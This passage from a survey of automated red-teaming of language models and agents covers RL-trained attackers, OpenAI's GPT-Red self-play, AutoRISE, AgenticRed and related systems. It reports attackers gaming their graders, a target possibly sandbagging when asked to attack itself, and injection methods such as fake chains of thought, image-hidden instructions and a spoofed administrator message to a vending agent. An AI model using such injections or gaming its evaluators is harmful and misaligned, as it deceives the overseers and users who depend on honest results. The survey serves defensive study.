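However, the attackers trained on several attacks in a row achieved their assigned goals only 3% of the time, and the one trained on single attacks did so 15% of the time. In the jailbreak experiment, the success reward was the average of the score on the goal's criterion and the moderation classifier's score. An attack that ignored the goal could still earn half the reward by triggering the classifier, and Beutel and colleagues report that this happened often. The success rates of 79% to 89% therefore measure how often the attacker provoked any flagged reply, not how often it achieved its assigned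 goal.

In the prompt-injection experiment, the goal's criterion was the only measure of success, so this shortcut did not exist. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, and the trained ones between 32% and 42%. The multi-step method with the style reward reached 35%, and its attacks varied more in style than the other trained attackers' did. However, the same kind of criterion was used to reward the attackers and to count their successes, so errors in it would affect both the training and the measured success rates.

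### Training the target as well

The target stayed the same in all of these experiments. If its developer trains it to resist the attacks, the attacker's old methods stop working and the attacker has to find others, so improving the target is also a way to keep the attacker from repeating the same attacks.

*MART* (2023), short for Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, is an early version of this idea for language models. In each round, an attacker model writes prompts, the target answers, and reward models score the results. According to the summary in *Transient Turn Injection* (2026), those scores are used to choose training data for both the attacker and the target. MART uses rejection sampling and fine-tuning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. The program generates many examples, keeps those with good scores, and trains the model to produce more like them.

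After four rounds, the rate at which the target broke its safety rules had fallen by 84.7% as scored by a reward model and by 53.7% as scored by people. These reductions are relative, so if 20 replies in 100 had broken the rules at the start, about 3 would still do so by the reward model's scores and about 9 by the human scores. The human figure is safer to use, because training on replies that a reward model selected tends to produce replies that reward models score highly.

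*Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) criticizes MART for attacking a target with weak safety training and for learning from all successful attacks equally. Its own system, APRT, retrains the attacker but not the target. One model expands a collection of 8,881 harmful requests, and a filter removes near-copies and requests that draw safe replies. A second model disguises each remaining request in several ways. Two reward models then check that the target's reply is both unsafe and helpful, which excludes nonsense and vague answers. APRT prioritizes difficult cases and retrains the second model on them before the next round.

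APRT was tested on models that are all now obsolete. With Llama 3 8B as the target, human graders judged that it succeeded on 54% of AdvBench requests, compared with 8% for AutoDAN. Prompts that worked on Llama 3 also succeeded on 50% of requests with GPT-4o and 39% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. APRT needed one round of training to reach its best result on Llama 2 but several on Llama 3, which suggests the newer model's weaknesses were harder to find.

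The automatic count mostly agreed with the human one, but on Claude it gave 25% when the human count was 39%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models become less accurate as the attacks become more sophisticated. This is a general problem for training, because the attacker keeps changing while the evaluator doesn't.

### TriPlay-RL: an evaluator that trains too

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by training the attacker, the defender (a target that is itself in training) and the evaluator in turn. All three start from the same Qwen3 model, in sizes of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

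The attacker gains reward for succeeding against several defenders and for keeping the meaning of the original request, and loses reward when an attack resembles its earlier successes. The defender gets −1 for a risky reply, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe reply that still helps the user. This should discourage the defender from refusing everything to stay safe. The evaluator learns to classify replies into these three kinds, using labels that a panel of other models chooses by majority vote.

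The largest attacker's success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68% over 16 rounds of training, with GPT-5.2 as a separate judge. After ten rounds, attacks from the JailbreakBench test set worked on the largest defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%, and its scores on reasoning tests barely changed. But these were fixed benchmark prompts, so the 4.6% figure doesn't measure how the defender would do against an attacker searching for new ones.

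Accuracy depended heavily on the evaluator's size. The largest evaluator improved from 97.0% to 98.2%, and the smallest from 48.2% to 56.2%. These figures may be too high, because Tan and colleagues kept only test replies on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed many of the difficult ones.

Their most useful experiment removed the three-way training, the diversity penalty or both. A diversity score near 0 means the attacks are almost identical.

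| Training | Diversity | Success on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three roles, with the penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| All three roles, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker only, with the penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker only, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker that had collapsed onto one pattern had the highest success rate on the weak model but almost never succeeded on the stronger one. A tester who looked only at the weak model's results would have chosen the attacker that was the worst of the four for any other use. Training the other roles increased variety far more than the penalty did. Tan and colleagues describe the full method's success rate as high on both models, but 6.6% is low.

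### GPT-Red: the attacker's tools and feedback

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger system of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as GPT-5.5 and trained mainly on prompt injection. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

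GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal, where it can write files and run programs, and the other sends attacks to the defender. GPT-Red saves an attack in a file and submits the file's location. The tool then inserts the text at a fixed place in the defender's task, such as the body of an e-mail, and the defender continues the task. GPT-Red gets back a record of what the defender did, often with token probabilities, and comments from judge models. It can edit the file and try again until it decides the attack is good enough or runs out of time.

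This is more feedback than PAIR's attacker had. Wallace and colleagues call the access black-box, but a customer attacking a commercial agent rarely sees its token probabilities or every step it took.

The terminal lets GPT-Red organize its own search. In one harmless exercise, the defender had to sort messages by the first car brand they mentioned. GPT-Red wrote a program that tested five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions fooled the defender every time and the fifth only once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the four. In another exercise, it found a secret number by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and testing which group contained it. GPT-Red can write a branching search like this when it needs one, whereas TAP has branching built into its program.

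### Self-play against many defenders

Self-play means training an attacker and a defender against each other so that both improve. Each round of GPT-Red's training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and an objective, such as sending a password to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red reads the user's latest request and the original text at that place. It tests attacks on the defender and submits one.
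3. The program rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach, and gives them a reward of zero.
4. The defender resumes its task with the submitted attack in place. The earlier trial runs do not count.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its objective. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

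In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and dropped when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attacks, such as text posing as new system instructions, appeared early, and more complicated ones later. Attackers from late in training were generally better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender, so they had apparently kept the ability to exploit old weaknesses.

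OpenAI's other attempts failed in ways that resemble Tan and colleagues' results. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did worse on other models and were more likely to repeat themselves. Self-play with only one defender also often narrowed to a few kinds of attack. Training against many defenders worked better, because an attack that breaks one may fail on another. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found for one model often failed on the other eight, so it had evidently learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

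### The scenarios

OpenAI made most of the training scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models for ordinary work. The program pauses the defender partway through a task and lets GPT-Red change one tool result or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red is not allowed to change files that a user would normally control, such as the standing instructions for a coding agent.

In the indirect scenarios, the attack might be in a web page, an e-mail, a calendar entry, the output of a software function or a file in a coding project. Some scenarios use images, and GPT-Red can make a picture with OpenAI's image generator and hide an instruction in it. For example, it made a realistic coffee-shop receipt that contained a false web address. In the direct scenarios, GPT-Red writes a chat message that tries to make the defender break a rule set by the developer, such as never revealing a PIN. A program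 can usually check whether the defender broke such a rule, which makes the reward more reliable than one based on a model's opinion.

A smaller part of the training used jailbreaks, scored by how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI excluded attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked for a translation, because a successful one would give the user nothing new.

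### More computing power for the attacker

Wallace and colleagues compared revised attacks with the same number of independent ones, which PAIR's experiments never did. They used an untrained attacker against a GPT-5-series model. One version of the attacker wrote independent attacks and kept the best, and the other used the query tool to revise its attacks after seeing the results. Both did better with more queries, but the version that revised its attacks broke the defender's rules in a larger share of cases for the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased. This is good evidence that feedback helps, at least for a recent model with a well-designed tool. It is weaker evidence about a much less capable attacker such as PAIR's Vicuna.

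Training added to this advantage. GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries when allowed to.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public competition in late 2025 in which participants tried to inject instructions into AI agents. The defender was GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had a single attempt and no queries. It did better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did best by a wide margin. The people wrote their attacks under competition conditions and without the feedback GPT-Red had, so the result reflects differences in access and computing power as well as skill. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

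In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They could choose which scenarios to attempt and apply lessons from one to the next. Over three runs each, they did about equally well on the easy scenarios. The benefit of GPT-Red's training appeared mainly on the harder ones, where it kept finding successful attacks after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

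GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine in OpenAI's office, built by Andon Labs and run by an AI agent, Vendy, that sets prices and orders stock. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It added false details to make its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real agent, although GPT-Red had a description of the system that an outsider might lack.

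### The measured effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and it used GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6. It included the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks in the training and kept the more successful half for testing. It also held some data sets and all of the agentic coding scenarios out of training.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
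|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and scenarios left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same competition | Resisted all of them, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the defender's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

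The 4% figure is the most informative because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adapt to it. OpenAI also ran this test without its products' other protections, which should make attacks easier. But the 4% is an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeded.

GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so it had already learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tended to use. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and was not trained further against GPT-5.6. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6, or one designed differently, would be a harder test.

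OpenAI did not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. The comparison with GPT-5.1 can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution either, because the models differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment with smaller models gives better evidence. Defenders trained in self-play improved faster and became more resistant to direct injections than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even one with the query tool.

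### OpenAI's claims and the outside evidence

Nearly all of these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own attacker on its own models. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called self-play a good approach and the results promising, but she had not tested OpenAI's findings herself. The article also reports OpenAI's figures for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 rate is much higher than 4%, presumably because OpenAI chose those attacks for their strength.

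GPT-Red found an attack that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. The injected text imitates the notes that a reasoning model writes to itself, and the defender then treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. OpenAI's researchers said they had not seen this kind of attack before, but after the article appeared, a team with no connection to OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that it had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. The team's work was part of a winning entry in a red-teaming contest that OpenAI had launched in August 2025.

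OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version of the attack before the other team first described theirs in a blog post, and it changed its paper to acknowledge the concurrent work. Only OpenAI's own account supports that order of events. Whoever was first, people could find the attack without a training run of this size. The outside team's work also helps confirm independently that the weakness was real, since they found it in a different model, GPT-OSS-20B.

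OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments unless OpenAI gives them access. They can still attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that take several turns, and the article describes it as weak at back-and-forth conversation. OpenAI still uses human red teamers, and sometimes asks GPT-Red to look for variations on an attack that a person devised.

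### False wins and attackers that exploit the scorer

An evaluator error does more damage in training than in a search like PAIR's, where a false success ends the search for one objective. In training, a false success changes the attacker's weights and makes similar attacks more likely for every later objective.

Some of OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit their graders in this way. In one direct scenario, the developer's rules banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checked the replies. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use such ambiguous cases. These wins reveal an unclear rule or a crude checker, but hardly a security problem. OpenAI also used a collection of them as one of its tests of direct injection, so some of GPT-5.6's improvement on that test may come from learning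 how the checker interprets the rules.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, studied false wins at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their attacker is a version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals largely removed, and its targets are the filters and rules that protect the bank's language models. In each round it writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. The program compares every attack with the others for the same goal:

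$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+0.1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attack $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attacks with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose all 12 attacks fail, but the scorer mistakenly gives one of them a reward of 1 instead of 0. The mean is 0.083 and the standard deviation 0.28, so the misjudged attack gets an $A_i$ of about 2.4 and each of the others about −0.2. The program would then train the attacker to write more prompts like the misjudged one, and the group contains no real success to counteract this.

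Liu and colleagues examined two sources of false wins. In one task, the attacker has to hide specific personal information, such as a telephone number, from a detector. If it leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector finds nothing and the attack appears to succeed. In other tasks, the judge gives credit for some bad behaviour even though the target did not do what the goal required.

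To catch attacks that left out the prescribed value, they compared several ways of checking for it. On 800 of the attacker's own prompts, an earlier language-model check wrongly reported the value as present in 13.5% of the prompts that lacked it. The rate was 2.5% for Jev, a commercial model built for yes-or-no decisions, and 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Jev also missed the value in 3.0% of the prompts that contained it, and the attacker then gets no reward for a disguise that worked. Jev typically took 0.18 seconds per check and Opus took 3.6 seconds, a large difference in a training run with thousands of attacks.

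To test for credit given to the wrong goal, they collected 274 cases in which Opus had recorded a success but the target had not done what the goal required. One of the researchers confirmed each case by hand. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81%. A judge that rejected nearly everything would also score well on this test, but Jev rejected only about a third of all the successes that Opus had recorded in a larger set. It therefore seems to have picked out the false ones, though it may also have rejected some real ones.

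Training a third model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92% of replies. That makes Laya a fast substitute for Opus, but it may also have learned Opus's mistakes, and Liu and colleagues did not test it on the 274 false wins.

They ran all of these comparisons on saved attacks and replies and did not retrain an attacker with the better checks, so the experiments can't show that such an attacker would have found more real weaknesses. The 274 cases also don't prove that the attacker had learned to exploit Opus, since a judge can make mistakes that nobody is trying to cause. A direct test would train two attackers from the same starting point, one with each judge, and have people count each attacker's real successes.

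## AI agents as targets and as designers of the test (2025 to 2026)

Unlike a chat model, an agent can delete files, send e-mails or pay out money, so a test has to cover its actions as well as what it writes. GPT-Red attacked such agents. Researchers have also started using agents to run the tests, and in some cases a coding agent rewrites the attack program.

### How the loop changes when the target uses tools

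Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that reads customers' e-mails, looks up orders and pays refunds. The attacker's objective is to get a refund for an order that does not qualify. The attacker can ask the agent for the refund directly or hide a prompt injection in an e-mail that an employee will ask the agent to summarize.

The target's response is now a trajectory, the whole sequence of its messages, its tool calls and the results the tools returned. The shop's agent might open the e-mail, look up the order, pay the refund and then write an ordinary summary that doesn't mention it. An evaluator that read only the summary would miss the attack. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, write one round as

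$$\tau_k=\mathrm{Exec}(q,x_k),\qquad y_k=\mathcal J(q,\tau_k)$$

where $q$ is the task, $x_k$ is the attack in round $k$, and $\tau_k$ is the trajectory together with the state in which it leaves the environment. The evaluator $\mathcal J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For the shop, it could look in the payments database for the refund. A check like this makes fewer mistakes than a model's opinion of a text, but it detects only the changes that someone programmed it to look for.

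Judging each action separately isn't enough either, because actions that look harmless one by one can together produce a harmful result (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent whose six routine edits to a configuration file together remove the security scan that new code has to pass.

The program also has to reset the environment before each round, much as PAIR starts a new conversation for every prompt. Suppose the first attack on the shop fails but gets the agent to mark the order as returned. A second attack might then succeed only because of that change, and the tester would record a prompt that doesn't work on its own. A failed attack could also make later ones harder, such as by leading the agent to flag the customer as suspicious. The reset should cover any memory the agent keeps between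 sessions, because *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists writing to that memory as an attack, along with messages from a compromised agent to the others it works with.

### Asking the target why an attack failed

Agents can fail to carry out an attack for reasons that look the same from outside. The shop's agent may have recognized the hidden instruction, or it may never have opened the e-mail because a tool returned an error. The attacker should respond differently in each case. Kang and colleagues therefore split the attacker's work into two roles, a critic that explains why the last attack failed and a proposer that writes the next one. Their loop gives the first role to the target:

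1. Run the attack on the target in a freshly reset environment.
2. Stop if the evaluator finds that the attack succeeded.
3. Otherwise, continue the target's own session and ask it where the attack failed, what stopped it and what would have to change.
4. Send this diagnosis, without the rest of the session, to a separate attacker.
5. The attacker writes the next attack from the diagnosis and the record of earlier attempts.

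They tested the loop on DTAP-BENCH, a set of simulated workplaces covering telecoms, office workflows, customer records and code. The targets were Gemini 3.1 Pro in one agent framework and GPT-5.1 in two. A framework, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The target, critic and proposer always used the same model, so the comparison is between sessions of that model. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

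| Critic | Proposer | Direct requests | Prompt injections | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target's diagnosis helped most with injections, where success depends on what the agent read and what its tools returned. Removing the target's reasoning from the session before asking for the diagnosis lowered attack success by 6 to 17 percentage points in the four settings tested. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the target's reasoning, which an outside critic would not normally have.

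When the target also wrote the next attack, attack success fell by more than the target's diagnosis had raised it. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. In one of the two GPT-5.1 frameworks, however, the target refused on only 3.6% of tasks, and success on direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging, in which a model does a task worse than it could, though they don't claim to know the model's motive. A simpler possible explanation is that the separate attacker writes better attacks because it works in a session set up for that task and keeps a history of earlier candidates.

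The results for GPT-5.5 support only half of the paper's title. Using the target as critic with a separate proposer again worked best in all four settings. But in three of the four, having the target do both jobs worked better than having it do neither, so GPT-5.5 was not an especially poor proposer.

Some of the detailed figures need checking. The paper reports its largest gain, 22.3 points, for direct requests in the workflow domain, and only 2.4 points for telecoms, yet its category tables print the same direct-request figures for both domains. An appendix lists the number of tasks, the round limit and the number of repeated runs among the details still to be supplied. Without those, it is hard to tell whether the overall gain of 5.9 points is due to chance.

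The method also requires access to the target's session. A developer testing its own agent has that access, but an outsider who plants an instruction in an e-mail can't ask the victim's agent why it ignored the instruction.

### AutoRISE: an agent that edits the attack program

In all the loops described so far, the attacker's prompts change, and sometimes its strategies or weights do too, but people wrote the program that runs them. In April 2026, *AutoRISE*, from researchers at Microsoft, let a coding agent edit that program too. The whole attack procedure is one Python file containing the prompt templates, the mix of techniques, the rules for choosing targets and the order in which everything runs. The first version, called the seed strategy, has nine familiar techniques, such as role play and hypothetical framing.

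The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, can edit this file and nothing else. A separate harness, which the agent can't change, contains the targets, the evaluators and the scoring formula. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the results of the last cycle, including success rates by technique and by target, the evaluators' reasons and its own notes.
2. It writes down a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, and edits the file to test it.
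3. The harness runs the new program for five minutes against a pool of targets.
4. GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each judge every reply, and an attack succeeds if at least two of them agree that it did.
5. The program keeps the edit if the score rose and undoes it otherwise.

The score is

$$S=0.6\,r+0.1\,(d+n+c+g)$$

where $r$ is the success rate, $d$ measures how varied the prompts are, $n$ is the share of prompts unlike those of the last three cycles, $c$ is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and $g$ is the share of targets with at least one. Suppose a program has a success rate of 0.50, a variety of 0.40, a novelty of 0.90 and full coverage of categories and targets. Its score is $0.30+0.04+0.09+0.20=0.63$. An edit that raises the success rate to 0.55 but lowers novelty to 0.50 scores 0.62, so the program undoes it.

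The published pseudocode compares each score only with the previous cycle's score. If a program scores 0.70 and the next edit scores 0.50, the loop undoes the edit, but it would then accept a third version that scored 0.60. Comparing each edit with the best version so far would avoid this.

At first, the evaluators were too inaccurate to use in the loop. With StrongREJECT's instructions, the panel often counted replies as successes when they discussed a topic without helping with it, and on average only 66.5% of the successes it reported on three human-labelled data sets were real. New instructions to judge whether the reply would materially enable harm raised this to 91.3%, but the share of real successes that the panel found fell from 90.6% to 86.0%.

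### What the editing added

The best evidence of the agent's contribution comes from comparing three versions of it with different permissions. Each started from the seed strategy and ran for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add new written techniques, making it similar to AutoDAN-Turbo. The third could change anything in the file. Over the last 13 cycles, their success rates averaged 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively.

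So retuning the seed techniques achieved much less than rewriting the program. The advantage of rewriting over adding techniques is less certain, because the best cycles of the second and third versions reached 83% and 85%. The agent with full access kept its rate up longer, partly by writing functions that combine techniques and choosing different ones for different harm categories. The experiment tested only one target, which is now old.

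The seed strategy stalled at a success rate of 1% to 2% on two harder targets, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Over 150 cycles, the agent added two methods that produced 97% of that run's successes. One used a cipher, and the other placed a long series of harmless examples before the request. The agent may not have come up with either method itself, because its instructions included a list of attack techniques and hints for frontier models, and many-shot prompts like the second method were already well known.

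The researchers selected 200 successful prompts from this run and sent them to the same two models again. The prompts worked 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 1% to 2%, which covers every attempt, because the 200 prompts were chosen from the successful ones. A single success still seems to depend heavily on luck, since each prompt had worked at least once on one of the two models and most repeat attempts failed.

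A second set of 200 prompts came from a run against four easier models. On five models that the agent had not attacked, these prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, 17 points more than the best existing collection. But one of the five was GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to a model in the training pool, and 88% of the prompts worked on it. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the averages are 28.0% for the new set and 19.5% for the existing collection, which halves the lead.

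The two runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours. The run against easier models produced 579 successes at about 7 cents each, and the harder run produced 258 at about 29 cents each. The evaluators accounted for more than half of the cost because three models read every reply.

### AgenticRed: a new attack system in every generation

AutoRISE improves one program step by step, whereas *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several complete attack systems in each generation. The model, GPT-5, receives an archive of earlier systems with their success rates and writes new ones as code. *AgenticRed* tests each new system on a small set of *HarmBench* behaviours, then runs a full evaluation of the best one and adds it to the archive. It also keeps a store of failed prompts across generations so that later systems don't repeat them.

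The archive started with two human-designed systems, the better of which succeeded on 50% of behaviours against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Within six generations, GPT-5 had written one that reached 96%. Systems for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B reached 98% and 100%. The systems also worked on models they had not been designed for, succeeding on 100% of behaviours against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5, although the paper's text gives the last figure as 44%.

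The comparison with older attacks is less reliable, because Yuan and colleagues took the other methods' scores on these commercial models from another paper. In that paper, X-Teaming scored 95.5% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Haiku, so the new systems beat it by a small margin on both.

The designs were not very new. The best system is a genetic algorithm, like AutoDAN, and joins the first half of one successful prompt to the second half of another. In one series of ten generations, every system used this method and attack templates. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the designer falls back on red-teaming papers in its training data. The search also depended on its starting point, and stopped improving after the second generation when they removed the better of the two human-designed systems from the archive.

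These systems query the *HarmBench* classifier while they search, and the same classifier counts the successes, so the search could exploit the classifier's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues tested for this in two ways. In one of the two checks, StrongREJECT gave the replies average scores of 0.58 on Llama 2 and 0.59 on Llama 3, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are far above those for older attacks, but they suggest that many of the replies counted as successes were incomplete or of poor quality.

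Five people also labelled 200 replies. The published error rates imply that the classifier accepted 151 of these and that people rejected 13 of those 151, so most of the reported successes were real. However, people rejected 52 replies in all, and the classifier had accepted a quarter of them. That error rate is high for a system that can keep trying until the classifier accepts a reply.

### Agent Hacks Agents: storing the reason an attack worked

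AutoRISE and AgenticRed keep programs that worked. If such a program fails on a new version of the target, the tester can't tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the old attack doesn't suit the new version. AHA, a system proposed by Mao and colleagues, instead records why an attack works, the condition it depends on and an observation that would prove the explanation wrong. In one entry, the explanation is that a claim to own an account can take the place of proof. The condition is that a privileged action needs no separate authorization, and evidence that the agent had checked ownership would refute the explanation.

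A researcher agent directs the work. For each attempt, one of its helpers commits to a hypothesis before another writes the attack, so that the hypothesis cannot be changed afterwards to fit the result. The attack runs in a fresh sandbox, an isolated copy of the target's working environment. A third helper then reads the trajectory and decides whether it confirms the hypothesis, refutes it or leaves it open. Every ten attempts, a critic with no memory of the earlier work looks for weak hypotheses and for successes that only exploit the scoring.

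An explanation joins the permanent collection after at least three confirmations and one real success, provided that

$$\frac{n_{\text{conf}}+1}{n_{\text{obs}}+2}\ge 0.6$$

where $n_{\text{conf}}$ is the number of confirmations and $n_{\text{obs}}$ the number of tests with a clear result. Three confirmations in five tests give $4/7=0.57$, which is too low. Another confirmation gives $5/8=0.63$, which is enough.

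The six targets were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each run with three models. Mao and colleagues took tasks from three benchmarks and held some out for the final test, in which each method had one attack per task and no feedback. The table averages the results over the six targets.

| Method | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 76.1% | 22.6% | 42.2% | 47.0% |
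| AutoRISE's program | 54.1% | 6.3% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| The benchmarks' published attacks | 60.0% | 8.0% | 42.9% | 37.0% |

Mao and colleagues report as their main result that AHA beat AutoRISE, the strongest of the five search methods they compared it with, by 14.2 points. But the attacks published with the benchmarks, which involved no search, did better on average than all five methods. AHA leads those attacks by 10 points, but it has no lead over them on DTap.

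The choice of model also favoured AHA. Its researcher ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the other methods mostly wrote attacks with Qwen 3.7 Max. When Mao and colleagues ran AHA on Qwen against one target, it tied with the best other Qwen-based method on AgentHazard and led by 11 points on AgentDyn and 1 point on DTap. A good part of its advantage elsewhere may therefore come from the stronger model.

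Their ablation experiments are more persuasive. Removing the observation that would refute an explanation lowered the success rate by 13.4 points on average. In one setting, the critic mattered mainly on held-out tasks, where removing it lowered the success rate by 17.8 points. During the search, removing it lowered the rate only from 74.0% to 72.5%.

Developers can also use an explanation to decide what to repair. Mao and colleagues found 117 explanations, in eight families, and wrote one patch per family, such as a check for authorization before any privileged action. Together the patches lowered attack success on AgentHazard from 76% to 35%, 14 percentage points lower than with the strongest general filter. However, this static test used attacks found before the patches existed, and an adaptive attacker might do considerably better.

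### A controller that decides when to stop editing

Rewriting an attack system uses tokens that could have gone on attacks. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate*, trained a model to decide when another change is worth its cost. Their attacker is a group of agents connected in a graph, which fixes who does what, in which order and with what information. After each attempt, the controller chooses one of four actions:

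- Continue runs the same graph again.
- Refine rewrites the instructions of one or more agents.
- Restructure changes the agents, their order or the information they receive.
- Lock keeps the graph as it is for the rest of the objective, so the program no longer spends tokens on asking the controller.

The controller sees a record of what each agent received. Suppose one agent reviews a draft attack and writes useful notes, but the agent that writes the final version never gets them. The controller couldn't tell this from the target's refusal, but it can see it in the record and add the missing connection.

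To train the controller, Xing and colleagues took a half-finished run, tried each of the four actions from that point, and continued the run five times after each action. An action became a training example if it clearly raised success without using many more resources, or used fewer resources without lowering success. A frozen copy of the *HarmBench* classifier judged every reply.

The main test gave each method up to 8 million tokens per objective, counting every call to the controller, agents, target and evaluator. The target in this table is Llama 3.1 70B.

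| Method | Success | Average tokens per objective | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5% | 2.45 million | 18.4 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 79.0% | 3.85 million | 13.8 |
| AgenticRed | 82.5% | 5.60 million | 11.5 |
| EvoSynth, which evolves attack programs | 83.1% | 5.20 million | 10.8 |
| Learned controller | 84.5% | 3.35 million | 7.6 |
| Learned controller, unable to lock | 84.3% | 4.25 million | 7.8 |

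Locking cut token use by about a fifth and made little difference to the success rate. Without training, the controller reached a success rate of only 75.0% and used 4.85 million tokens, so it needed training to learn when to edit.

PAIR needs more queries than any other method in the table but fewer tokens. Dividing tokens by the success rate gives 3.6 million tokens per success for PAIR and 4.0 million for the learned controller. A tester who wants the most successes for the money might choose PAIR and use the controller for the objectives where PAIR fails. The token counts leave out the controller's training, which could take up to 10,240 partial runs (512 objectives, four actions per objective and five continuations per action).

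Some of the published rates don't fit the stated number of runs. Testing 159 behaviours three times each makes 477 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 477 rounds to 83.1%. In a second test with 300 runs, Xing and colleagues report 78.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which would be 235.5 successes. Until these figures are explained, a difference of one or two points should not count as evidence that one method is better than another.

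### Dreadnode's three-hour test

Software from Dreadnode, a security company, includes more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers. Choosing among them normally takes an expert who can write code. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes the company's agent, which takes a goal that the operator states in ordinary language, selects the attacks, writes the program, runs it and reports the results.

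In the company's May 2026 case study, one operator, who wrote no code, used the agent to test Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals. The agent ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 attempts, in about three hours. It used TAP, Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, with four transformations and the unaltered prompt.

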